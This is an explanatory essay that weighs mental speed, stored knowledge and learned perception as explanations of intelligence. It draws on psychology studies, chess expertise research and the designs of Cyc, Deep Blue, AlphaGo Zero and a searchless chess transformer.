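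The other method uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity. Averaging the recordings from many trials leaves a wave with several peaks. The earliest peaks reflect sensory processing. Later ones, such as the P3 at roughly 300 milliseconds, accompany processes such as evaluating the stimulus and updating memory. In a study of 134 people, the later peaks came sooner in more intelligent people, and their timing accounted for about 80% of the variance in intelligence (a latent correlation of −0.89). The early sensory peaks came no sooner in more intelligent people, which counts against the view that intelligence rests on faster senses.

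The researchers doubted their own figure, because correlations this large are very rare in research on individual differences. In *How robust is the relationship between neural processing speed and cognitive abilities?*, Schubert, Löffler and colleagues (2023) repeated the work with 148 new participants. The latent correlation was between −0.49 and −0.78, depending on how they processed the recordings, and on average the timing of the later peaks accounted for 35% of the variance in intelligence. That is still far more than the 10% or less that a single reaction time task typically shares with intelligence.

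### Making people faster

To test whether speed makes people intelligent, researchers have to change people's speed and see whether their reasoning changes too. *Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018) did this by giving 47 people nicotine through the skin. Each participant took the tests with both nicotine and a placebo, in a double-blind design. Nicotine shortened reaction times in the memory scanning task and made the P3 arrive sooner, but it had no statistically significant effect on intelligence test scores. The researchers concluded that their results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence.

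That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues on the same experiment, reports a p-value of 0.078 for the test scores, not far from the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect accounted for an estimated 5% of the variance in test scores, compared with 8% for reaction times and 12% for the P3. The abstract doesn't report whether test scores rose or fell. If they rose, the experiment hardly counts against the speed account.

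The sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit. If nicotine made people faster by a fifth of a standard deviation, and half of that gain carried over to test scores, scores would rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.5 IQ points. Even if people's scores in the two sessions correlated at 0.8, chance would typically move the average of 47 people by about 1.4 points, so the experiment would usually miss the effect.

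An earlier experiment had the opposite result. *Smoking and Raven IQ* reports that people scored significantly higher on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of completing geometric patterns, in a session when they smoked than in one when they didn't. This is weak evidence for the speed account, because it is hard to hide from people whether they are smoking, and regular smokers may do worse than usual when they go without. Nicotine may also affect attention, so even a clear gain would have more than one explanation.

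Schubert and Frischkorn suspect that speed and intelligence correlate because both depend on the brain's structure. Signals travel faster along nerve fibres that are thicker and better insulated, and people whose fibres are in better condition tend to do better on tests of mental ability. Nicotine temporarily changes the brain's chemistry but not its wiring. Deary mentions that some genetic influences affect both inspection time and intelligence, which also fits a common cause. However, Schubert and Frischkorn also describe studies that followed children as they grew up. In these studies, the condition of the fibres predicted later changes in speed, which predicted changes in working memory and then in reasoning. If that sequence is causal, speed does contribute to intelligence, but over years of development.

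Training can change mental speed for longer than a dose of nicotine does. In *Mechanisms of Training-Related Change in Processing Speed*, Reinhartz, Strobach and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 30 young adults who had trained for 20 sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether 1,500 pairs of faces, numbers or patterns were the same or different. Their drift rates kept rising throughout the training, while most of the change in their caution and in the time they spent on processes other than the decision came early.

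These gains are on the trained tasks, but the speed account also requires improvement on tasks that people haven't practised. Reinhartz and colleagues note that other research has linked speed training to better cognitive and everyday functioning and to a later onset of dementia, but they leave to future work whether their participants' gains are connected to any wider benefit. Cognitive training programmes in general have had mixed results. A rise in drift rate after 10,000 pairs of faces might also reflect learned recognition, since people may have learned which features of a face are worth comparing.

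Another way to test the speed account is to remove the time pressure. Ackerman (2022), in *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, describes research from the first half of the twentieth century that varied how strictly tests were timed. It found that working quickly and solving hard problems are separate abilities. In some tests, such as matching digits to symbols, nearly everyone would get almost everything right with enough time. In others, some people can't do the harder items even with extra time, which is difficult to explain if minds differ only in speed.

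### Tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning

Ackerman mainly asks whether intelligence tests should measure mental processes, such as reasoning and working memory, or content, such as vocabulary and general information. He points out that no item measures only one of them. Even a reaction time task has to use some content, such as lights or digits, and a vocabulary question requires a person to understand it and search her memory.

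People also differ in how much they rely on recall or reasoning to answer the same question. An adult may remember that the square root of 144 is 12, while a child has to try one number after another. If asked for the distance from New York to London, one person might recall the figure and another might work it out from the length of the flight and the speed of an airliner. Psychologists therefore can't tell from a correct answer alone whether someone remembered it or worked it out. They can only say whether a test depends more on process or on content.

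With that qualification, tests of content seem to predict school and college grades better. The comparison is fairest when the same people take both kinds of test, as in one study that Ackerman cites. It used the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose verbal part depends heavily on knowledge and whose performance part includes tasks such as copying a design with blocks. Among 98 high-school students, verbal scores correlated with grades at 0.63 and performance scores at 0.44, or about 40% and 19% shared variance. Among 335 college students, already a selected group, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.24.

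A meta-analysis of studies in schools found a smaller gap, with corrected correlations of 0.53 for verbal tests and 0.44 for nonverbal ones. The verbal tests included verbal reasoning, so this comparison doesn't fully separate knowledge from reasoning either. Ackerman himself thinks the evidence is too thin for a firm conclusion.

Using grades to compare mental speed with stored knowledge is also biased towards knowledge. Exams largely test what pupils know, so a knowledge test may predict grades partly because both measure the same thing. A pupil who has read a lot of history will do well on history questions in an intelligence test and again in the history exam, whether or not she learns anything in between. Ackerman makes the related point that prediction depends on how well the test matches the outcome. A mathematics test predicts achievement in science and engineering better than a verbal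 test does, even when both measure general ability equally well.

The overlap is partly a flaw in the method, but it may also reflect how people learn. Ackerman describes the view that, for anyone older than a newborn, differences in new learning depend mostly on what people can carry over from existing knowledge and skills. Someone who knows algebra will follow a physics lesson more easily than someone equally clever who doesn't. Knowledge would then raise grades by making people better learners, but a correlation between a knowledge test and grades can't separate this effect from the overlap.

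### Investment theory

Raymond Cattell's investment theory explains why people who reason well also tend to know a lot. They invest their reasoning ability, or fluid intelligence, in learning, and the knowledge and skills they accumulate are their crystallized intelligence. According to Ackerman, Cattell adopted the idea from Donald Hebb, who had studied patients with brain damage. Strokes or seizures late in life tended to impair patients' reasoning but not their knowledge and skills, while damage in childhood was more likely to impair both. This makes sense if people need reasoning ability to build up knowledge but not to keep it.

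On this theory, knowledge is partly a record of past reasoning, so its correlation with success is hard to interpret. Suppose a well-read lawyer regularly wins arguments against a colleague who has read less. She may win because of what she knows, or she may have been the better reasoner since childhood, which led to both her reading and her victories. Giving the colleague the same books would help him a great deal in the first case and much less in the second.

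### What an extra year of school does

Some people get more schooling than others for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as laws and birth dates, which lets researchers test whether schooling itself raises IQ scores. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* summarises a meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob of 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. An additional year of education raised IQ scores by roughly 1 to 5 points, depending on the method.

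Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, separate the three methods that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined. The first uses the cut-off date for starting school, which can leave children born a few weeks apart with a whole year's difference in schooling. It gives an estimated gain of 5.23 IQ points from starting a year earlier. The second compares people before and after governments raised the minimum amount of compulsory schooling, and gives 2.06 points per year. The third follows the same people through higher education, adjusting for their childhood intelligence, and gives 1.20 points per year.

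Norway's school reform is an example of the second method. Between 1955 and 1972 the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes an analysis of over 100,000 men who took an IQ test at 19, when they entered military service. Each extra year of school added 3.7 IQ points. The timing of the reform in each area was essentially random, so cleverer teenagers' tendency to stay at school longer can't easily explain the gain.

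That tendency is a serious problem for the estimate for higher education. If two children both score 110 at the age of ten and only one later goes to university, that one was probably the more able all along, because the childhood test contains some error. An analysis that treats them as equally able will count a difference that already existed as an effect of university. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this and for the coarse scoring of the adult test in data from a large British study, the benefit fell to 0.4 points per year. Another limitation is that the adult test measured numeracy, which is at best a stand-in for intelligence.

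*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses genetic variants associated with longer education as a natural lottery, and finds effects in both directions. More intelligent people stay in education longer, as investment theory would predict, and an additional year of education raises intelligence by about 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points. The methods used to study this question have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement that school raises test scores is fairly convincing, though the benefit of university remains doubtful.

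It is less clear what schooling improves. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes the main purpose of school as training particular knowledge and skills, but suggests how it might also raise reasoning scores. Pupils may learn better strategies and become used to tests, or years of mental exercise may change the brain. If strategies are responsible, educated people take mental steps no faster than before but choose more useful ones. Their advantage would then come from learning, though not from knowing more facts.

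### Ageing

The abilities that school develops together change differently as people age. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2019) report in *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences* that fluid intelligence starts to decline in young or middle adulthood, while crystallized intelligence stays fairly stable until late in life. Mental speed also declines. Investment theory predicts much of this, because what people have already learned should survive a decline in the ability they used to learn it. If intelligence were only speed, it would be hard to explain why knowledge holds up.

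The speed account does better for reasoning. Ritchie, Tucker-Drob and Deary (2014), in *A strong link between speed of visual discrimination and cognitive ageing*, tested the inspection time and fluid intelligence of people born in 1936, at about ages 70, 73 and 76. Of the 1,091 who began, 628 provided full data. Fluid intelligence fell by about 0.05 standard deviations a year, or around 4 IQ points over the six years. The latent correlation between inspection time performance and fluid intelligence was 0.46. The correlation between changes in the two was higher, at 0.78, but less certain. It means that people whose inspection time performance deteriorated most also tended to lose the most reasoning ability.

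Studies that compare people of different ages also link speed to mental ability. Schubert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 91 studies in which speed shared 71–79% of the age-related variance in mental abilities. Age-related variance is only part of the total variance between people. If age accounted for 20% of the variance in test scores, speed would share about 14 to 16 of those 20 percentage points.

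Slowing could cause the decline in reasoning, for example by limiting how much a person can hold in working memory. It could equally be an early symptom of wear in the nervous system that damages reasoning directly. Ritchie and colleagues say their results can't settle which causes which. Schubert and colleagues point out that sharpness of the senses also shares much of the age-related variance in intelligence. It would be odd to conclude from this that people reason worse because their hearing has faded.

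Slowing with age also differs from the slowness that goes with lower intelligence among people of the same age. In data from 223 adults aged 18 to 61, Schubert and colleagues found that the time people took to register a stimulus and carry out a response, together with the timing of the later brain peaks, accounted for the link between age and lower fluid intelligence. The drift rate, the part of a reaction time most closely tied to intelligence in general, wasn't the main reason for the link. A 60-year-old may therefore be slower than a 25-year-old mostly in taking in information and giving answers, while evidence builds up in her mind at much the same rate.

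## Experiments on chess players and other experts

Psychologists who measure speed and reasoning usually choose tasks that nobody has practised. To study experts, they instead test people on a kind of problem they have worked on for years. Chess is a favourite subject because ratings measure players' strength precisely. A player's Elo rating rises after wins and falls after losses, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. Ordinary club players might have ratings of 1600 to 2000, masters start at about 2200, and the best players exceed 2700.

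### How masters choose a move

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters didn't calculate further ahead than weaker players, contrary to his expectation. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) describes sessions from 1938 to 1943 in which he showed players unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to choose a move while thinking aloud. Two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, took part.

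De Groot compared how five grandmasters and five experts, who were strong players but clearly weaker than the grandmasters, chose a move in one position. The longest sequence of moves each player worked out averaged 6.8 half-moves (single turns by one side) for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts. The grandmasters mentioned about 35 possible moves and the experts about 31. Yet four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, and none of the experts did.

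In de Groot's study, grandmasters mentioned roughly 3.5 moves per minute and experts 2.5. But the experts thought for longer, 12.8 minutes on average against 9.6, and still did worse. De Groot concluded that a master knows almost at once where to look, so the lines he calculates are the ones that matter.

Five players per group is a very small sample. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) gave the same position to 48 Swiss players, from club level to master, and found that search does differ with skill. Masters searched an average of 5.0 half-moves deep, and the weakest group 2.9. Masters also considered fewer different first moves, an average of 3.2 against 6.5 for players two levels below them. Ratings explained 29% of the variance in the quality of the chosen move, and still about 18% after Gobet controlled for how far and how widely players had searched.

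One of those weaker players searched deepest of all, to 23 half-moves. Gobet suggests that the player couldn't judge the positions he was imagining, so he didn't know when to stop searching.

### Five seconds at the board

De Groot thought the masters' advantage should show up in the first seconds of looking at a position. He gave four players between 2 and 15 seconds to look at each of 14 positions, then asked them to reproduce it from memory. Euwe scored 93% on average, de Groot himself (a master) 91%, an expert 70% and a weaker club player 53%. After five seconds with one crowded position, Euwe placed all 22 pieces correctly. He had also begun to consider the only winning move.

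Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether masters just have good memories by adding boards on which they had scattered the pieces at random. One master, one good club player and one beginner each saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. The table shows the average number of pieces they placed correctly on middle-game boards, which held 24 to 26 pieces. The figures for random boards are estimates from a graph.

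| Player | Positions from real games | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 2 |
| Good club player | 8 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 3 |

The master's lead disappeared when the pieces weren't arranged as they would be in a game, so he didn't have a better memory in general. He wasn't recalling particular games either. In a further test with nine new positions, he recognised four of the games within a second, but placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those and 79% in the other five.

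Experts keep a small advantage on random material, although textbooks came to report that they lose all of it. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments that used random boards. In 12 of them, the strongest group remembered more pieces than the weakest; Chase and Simon's was the exception. If skill made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would happen by chance only about 17 times in 10,000. Most of the individual experiments had not detected the difference because it is small and they tested few people. An extra 400 Elo points goes with remembering about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one.

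Gobet and Simon think masters keep this small lead because a random board sometimes contains a familiar arrangement by chance, and a player who knows more arrangements will notice more of them. In their computer simulations, a program that had learned patterns only from real games also recalled more of the random boards as it learned more patterns. The masters' lead on random boards is harder to explain if they remember positions by understanding the strategy, because a random board has none.

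Chess experts are better than novices at perception in the broad sense, but only for chess, and this doesn't require better eyesight. In *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010) gave both groups visual search tasks, and the experts did better only when the task involved chess.

### From stored patterns to seeing a threat

Chase and Simon's explanation is called chunking theory. Players repeatedly see the same small arrangements of pieces, such as a king in the corner behind a row of pawns, and each arrangement gradually becomes a single unit, or chunk, in long-term memory. A master is usually thought to have about 50,000 chunks. When she looks at a board, familiar arrangements trigger their chunks without conscious effort. Her short-term memory holds only a handful of items, like everyone else's, but each item can be a whole chunk.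 With five chunks of four or five pieces each, she can remember 20 to 25 pieces, while a beginner who remembers pieces one at a time can hold only four or five.

Recognising a chunk also brings to mind what tends to follow from it, such as a good move or a danger. A beginner has to work out whether a queen, a knight and a king add up to an attack. A master has seen that attack many times and notices it immediately, as a fluent reader sees a word rather than a row of letters.

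When de Groot himself was a participant, for example, he took in what the pieces in one position could do to one another better than he took in which pieces were there. Someone had mistakenly set up the position with a pawn where a bishop belonged. After seven seconds, de Groot knew that one of his pawns was under attack only once and that his opponent's king could still castle, but he couldn't say whether the bishop was on the board.

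Chase and Simon looked for chunks by timing the pauses between the pieces that players put down. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were usually related, for instance by standing side by side or defending one another. Pieces separated by longer pauses were related little more often than chance would predict. In middle-game positions the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4, as the theory requires. But the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 against 5.3, although under the theory everyone can hold about the same number in short-term memory. Experts also evidently store new chunks in long-term memory faster than the theory's estimate of about eight seconds each.

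Gobet and Simon developed template theory to deal with such problems. They proposed that the most common chunks grow into templates, which are larger patterns with a fixed core and blank slots. After a popular opening, for example, most pieces stand on their usual squares and a few vary from game to game. A master recognises the usual part as a whole and fills in the rest, at about a quarter of a second per item. Templates also include typical plans and a judgement of which side stands better.

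According to Gobet, templates make it easier to look far ahead because they bring moves to mind automatically, but they also make it less necessary because they provide an evaluation of the positions a player imagines. This could explain a puzzling result by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma. His master-level players examined 52 positions on average before choosing a move, while a stronger pair, an international master and a grandmaster, examined only 23.

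### Recognition against calculation

If masters win mostly by recognition, they should still play well when they have little time to calculate. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined blitz chess tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9.

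The correlation between results in blitz and slower chess shows that the same people tend to win at both speeds, but not that they play equally well at both. If every player became worse by the same amount in blitz, the correlation would still be perfect. Burns also found that time pressure narrows the gap between stronger and weaker players, though less so at higher levels, so the better players lose something when they have less time to calculate. Blitz still allows some calculation, because strong players sometimes spend over a minute and a half on a single move.

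*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, another paper by Gobet and Simon, used matches in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once. He had far less time per move than usual, but his results were only slightly below his normal standard, by about 100 Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent expects to score about 64%, and a drop of that size would still have taken Kasparov from first in the world to around tenth.

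In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst argued that calculation matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. They compared games that top grandmasters had played at about three minutes per move with games between the same players at under 30 seconds per move, and used a chess program to find blunders, meaning moves that lost the equivalent of at least one and a half pawns. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in fast ones, a difference Chabris and Hearst called substantial.

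Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replies that the same figures support recognition. The players had about a sixth of the time and made only 36% more blunders. He argues that if calculation were the key to their skill, losing that much time should have hurt their play far more. He adds that blunders are a crude measure, since top players more often lose through a build-up of small errors.

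Gobet's argument about the size of the effect is weaker than it looks, because the number of possible lines of play grows so quickly with depth. If a player considers three replies at every turn, looking two half-moves deeper means examining nine times as many positions. With a sixth of the time, she would therefore lose less than two half-moves of foresight, so even a player who relied entirely on calculation might not play much worse.

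A more direct way to separate recognition from deliberation is to compare a player's first idea with her final choice. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, gave players five minutes per position and recorded both. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) reports that the quality of the first move players mentioned accounted for 7.8% of the variance in their skill, and the quality of the move they finally chose for 15.2%. Stronger players had better first ideas, but in complex positions players at every level tended to find a better move by thinking longer. The 7.8% may not reflect recognition alone, because players often study a position for a minute or more before they mention any move.

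Chassy and colleagues therefore showed 63 players, some of them among the best in the world, 56 positions for only five seconds each. The players then judged which side stood better on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. Elo ratings accounted for 44% of the variance in the players' errors, and the stronger players took no longer to answer. Judgements were worse when the board held more pieces, which fits the idea that players build up their view of a position from chunks.

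Five seconds weren't enough for a reliable verdict, though. The world-class players were off by 1.17 steps on average, and the weakest group, who were still strong tournament players, by 1.58. The positions were spread evenly over the seven steps, so someone who answered "equal" every time would have been off by 1.71. Recognition separates better players from worse ones, but even the best players have to calculate to check their first impressions. Chess programs can make up for weaker recognition by examining far more positions than people can.

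### Recognising structure in physics problems

Experts recognise structure in written problems as well as in visible objects such as chess pieces. In 1981, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates, who had recently taken a mechanics course, tended to group problems that mentioned the same things, such as springs, pulleys or slopes. The PhD students grouped problems by the law that would solve them, so a block sliding down a ramp could go with a weight on a spring because both called for the conservation of energy.

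Both groups could read the problems, and both had studied the laws. But an undergraduate who could have stated the law of conservation of energy in an exam might still not notice that a problem was a case of it. Such a student lacked perception in the broad sense, which neither better eyesight nor hearing the law again would have given her. The groups were small, and people who go on to a PhD may have been better at physics from the start, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from experience.

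Gobet and Simon list several other fields, including electronics, computer programming, bridge and basketball, in which experts remember meaningful material better than novices but lose most or all of that advantage on scrambled material. In some studies, however, experts in music and dance kept an advantage on random sequences.

### Experience, facts and talent

Chess masters and radiologists are skilled at noticing what matters because of their stored experience. For experts, then, perception in the broad sense overlaps with knowledge as an explanation of ability. It competes only with the narrower claim that the better mind holds more facts.

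Chess counts against that narrower claim. A beginner can know every rule of the game and lose every time. De Groot mentions strong "natural players" who never studied chess theory, and he distinguishes a master's useful experience from encyclopedic knowledge. Masters do memorise facts, including long sequences of opening moves, but those facts don't explain how masters can judge a position they have never seen.

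A chess master's 50,000 patterns are more than a store of facts, because they also shape what the master notices in a position. Suppose a book listed them all, each with its recommended plan. A beginner with the book and plenty of time would probably play better than before, but the book wouldn't change what she notices. She would still have to find the entries that applied to her position and decide which mattered most when they conflicted, which the master does by recognition.

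One objection to treating expertise as stored experience is that people differ in how quickly they acquire it. De Groot himself thought it a dangerous mistake to assume that anyone would have picked up a master's experience, because he considered having built up so much of it the best proof of a special aptitude. Chase and Simon estimated that reaching a high level takes about 10,000 hours of practice, but two people who put in those hours need not end up equally strong. One reanalysis of earlier studies found that differences in deliberate practice account for about 34% of the variance in chess skill, after correction for measurement error. Starting age and teaching may explain some of the rest, but differences in how much people learn from the same practice could also explain much of it.

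General intelligence seems to explain only a little of the difference in chess skill between players. In 2016, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined the available studies and found that fluid reasoning correlated with chess skill at about 0.24, or 6% shared variance. The correlation was 0.32 among children and teenagers but only 0.11 among adults. Reasoning ability may help people learn the game and matter less once they have a large stock of patterns. Another possibility is that weaker reasoners tend to give up chess before adulthood, leaving a group too similar in reasoning ability to show a strong correlation.

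The objection is therefore right that stored experience can't fully explain why one person becomes a better player than another. A fast learner may notice more in each game, connect it better with what she already knows, or get through more positions in an hour, so perception, knowledge and speed are again all possible reasons for learning faster. But even a fast learner has to play or study the games before she can recognise the lessons in them.

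## Machines built mainly on knowledge, on search or on learned judgement

In people, talent, experience and speed are mixed together, but a machine's builder can choose how much to rely on each. Several famous AI systems relied heavily on one of the three, so their histories serve as experiments, though only rough ones because no designer left out the other two completely.

### Cyc and the bet on stored knowledge

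*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) argues for the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a system performs a task very competently mainly because of the specific knowledge it can bring to bear. Lenat and Feigenbaum counted methods and rules of thumb as knowledge, as well as facts, but wanted much of it written out explicitly so that a program could check and extend it. They also proposed that intelligence needs no reasoning methods beyond those AI researchers already understood.

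Lenat and Feigenbaum's main example was Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, almost 43 million structures are geometrically possible. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14.7 million. Rules for reading a mass spectrometer cut it to 1.28 million, and general chemistry cut it to 1.07 million. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) readings then left one. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that a designer could try to match this with a computer 43 million times as fast, or could ask chemists how they do it.

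The last step is less clear-cut. The program presumably gained new evidence along with the knowledge of how to use it, since rules for interpreting NMR readings are useless without a reading.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also made a general argument against relying on speed. The work of searching often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A chess program that considers 30 moves at every turn and looks six turns ahead has to examine 30⁶ positions, or 729 million. If it knew enough to consider only the three most promising moves each time, it would examine 3⁶, or 729. Without that knowledge, a processor 900 times as fast would let it look just two turns further.

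They allowed for exceptions with fixed targets, such as beating every human at chess, where a large enough increase in speed might be sufficient. They also observed that a million people could not find a cure for cancer in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years.

Programs like Dendral failed badly outside their specialities. A skin-disease program might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense in a form a computer could reason with. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, recording what each writer assumed readers already knew. For a sentence about using up coke to turn ore into metal, the team would add that both coke and ore must be worth less than the metal.

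Lenat and Feigenbaum expected Cyc's hand-written store of knowledge to need under a million entries, about 200 person-years of work, $50 million and a decade. They expected Cyc to then know enough to learn by reading, and eventually by doing its own research. They thought the hand-written store had to come first because a program that knows little learns slowly. Lenat thought his earlier discovery programs were limited because they knew too little.

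Lenat (1995) wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where it could support learning and language understanding, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes the writer Yuxi Liu, who put the whole project at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, without the promised breakthrough. That is ten times the planned labour and four times the planned cost.

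Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. Lenat had wanted Cyc to make everyday inferences like this one, but it was still far from human-level breadth.

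Critics think hand-written logic was the wrong way to give a machine common sense. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that many researchers saw Lenat's kind of logic as the past and machine learning as the future, and that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI".

Defenders see more value in what Cyc attempted. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make this kind of AI work. Marcus has long argued for combining it with neural networks, and if he is right, Cyc's explicit knowledge may have been only half of what was needed. Defenders could also argue that the project stopped before it reached the threshold at which learning takes off. But it far exceeded its planned budget, so Lenat and Feigenbaum at least badly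 misjudged where the threshold was.

Language models later learned a great deal of common knowledge from text without starting from a hand-written store. This counts against Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan more than against the Knowledge Principle, since those models contain a lot of knowledge.

### Deep Blue and the bet on search

Ten years after Lenat and Feigenbaum made their exception for chess, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) groups Deep Blue with programs based on minimax search. Such a program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards from those scores, assuming each side always chooses its best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets it skip lines of play that can't affect the final choice.

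Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, whereas the master-level players in Saariluoma's study examined about 50 before choosing a move. Deep Blue's designers built in chess knowledge, mainly in the rules for scoring positions, but those rules were cruder than a grandmaster's judgement. The machine still beat the best human player by examining vastly more positions, which supports the speed account for this task.

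IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, but its search method survived. In April 2026 a leading list rated Stockfish, which builds on that method, at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, a program that taught itself, at 3444. Stockfish no longer relies on search alone, because it now scores positions with a small neural network designed to be very fast (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*).

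### Learned judgement in AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its neural network, which takes in the board and recent moves. The network's policy output gives each possible move a probability, roughly how promising the move looks, and its value output estimates who will win.

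A tree search then checks these first impressions, one simulated line of play at a time:

1. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest total of two numbers: its average value so far, and a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention.
2. When it reaches a position it has not yet examined, the network evaluates that position once.
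3. The search uses the new value to update the averages of all the moves that led there.

After many simulations, the program favours the move that the search has tried most often.

The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability from the policy and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. Suppose one move has a probability of 40% and nine visits, and another has 10% and none. The second move's bonus is 2.5 times as large, so the search will try it unless the first has been giving clearly better results.

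Training makes the network imitate the search. After each batch of self-play games, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that its policy is closer to the moves the search preferred and its value estimate is closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes the next round of searching stronger. Lenat and Feigenbaum had noted that researchers often regard knowledge as "compiled search", which describes this process well. A judgement that took hundreds of simulations early in training may later take only one pass through the network.

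To measure how much the search still added after 40 days of training, Silver and colleagues entered the network in a tournament without search, where it played whichever move it rated most probable. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055. With search and five seconds per move, the same network reached 5,185. These Go ratings don't correspond to chess ratings.

An Elo gap predicts the share of points that the stronger player will win, counting a draw as half a point:

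expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Two players with equal ratings should each win 50% of their games. A player rated 200 points higher should win 76%, and one rated 400 points higher should win 91%. A gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. This figure is an extrapolation, because nobody has played that many games between them and the rating gap partly reflects results against players of intermediate strength.

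The network was still a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 in the same tournament, using search and 176 graphics processors. The network alone would be expected to score about 37% against it.

The search gets all its evaluations from the network, so the 2,130 points don't show that search matters more than judgement. In another experiment, Silver and colleagues varied judgement by training networks of different designs on the same games, while keeping the thinking time at five seconds per move. A better type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added around 600 more, partly because it ran more efficiently. The benefit of search therefore depends heavily on the judgement that guides it.

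AlphaGo Zero turned out not to need human knowledge to play Go well. A network trained on expert games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero learned about "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

Its successor, AlphaZero, applied the same method to chess and shogi. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Yet in a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

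AlphaZero won while examining roughly one position for every 900 that Stockfish examined. But it ran on specialised hardware, and its large neural network needed far more arithmetic to evaluate each position than Stockfish's scoring rules did. Whether AlphaZero was slower depends on whether speed is measured in positions or calculations.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a program could play chess without explicit search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave 15.3 billion examples. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The program scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

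The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human opponents, which is grandmaster level. It must have relied on learned recognition rather than looking up remembered positions, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The model also solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in that data.

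Against other programs on Lichess, the model's rating was only 2299, perhaps because programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely and don't resign lost positions. The model also had some help from Stockfish in finishing games. When all of its top five moves looked at least 99% certain to win, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among them, because the model otherwise tended to switch between winning plans.

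The table shows ratings from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs. For AlphaZero and Leela, the ratings without search come from their value networks, which judge the position after each legal move.

| Program | Without search | With search | Expected score of the version with search against the one without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 94% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 | 93% |
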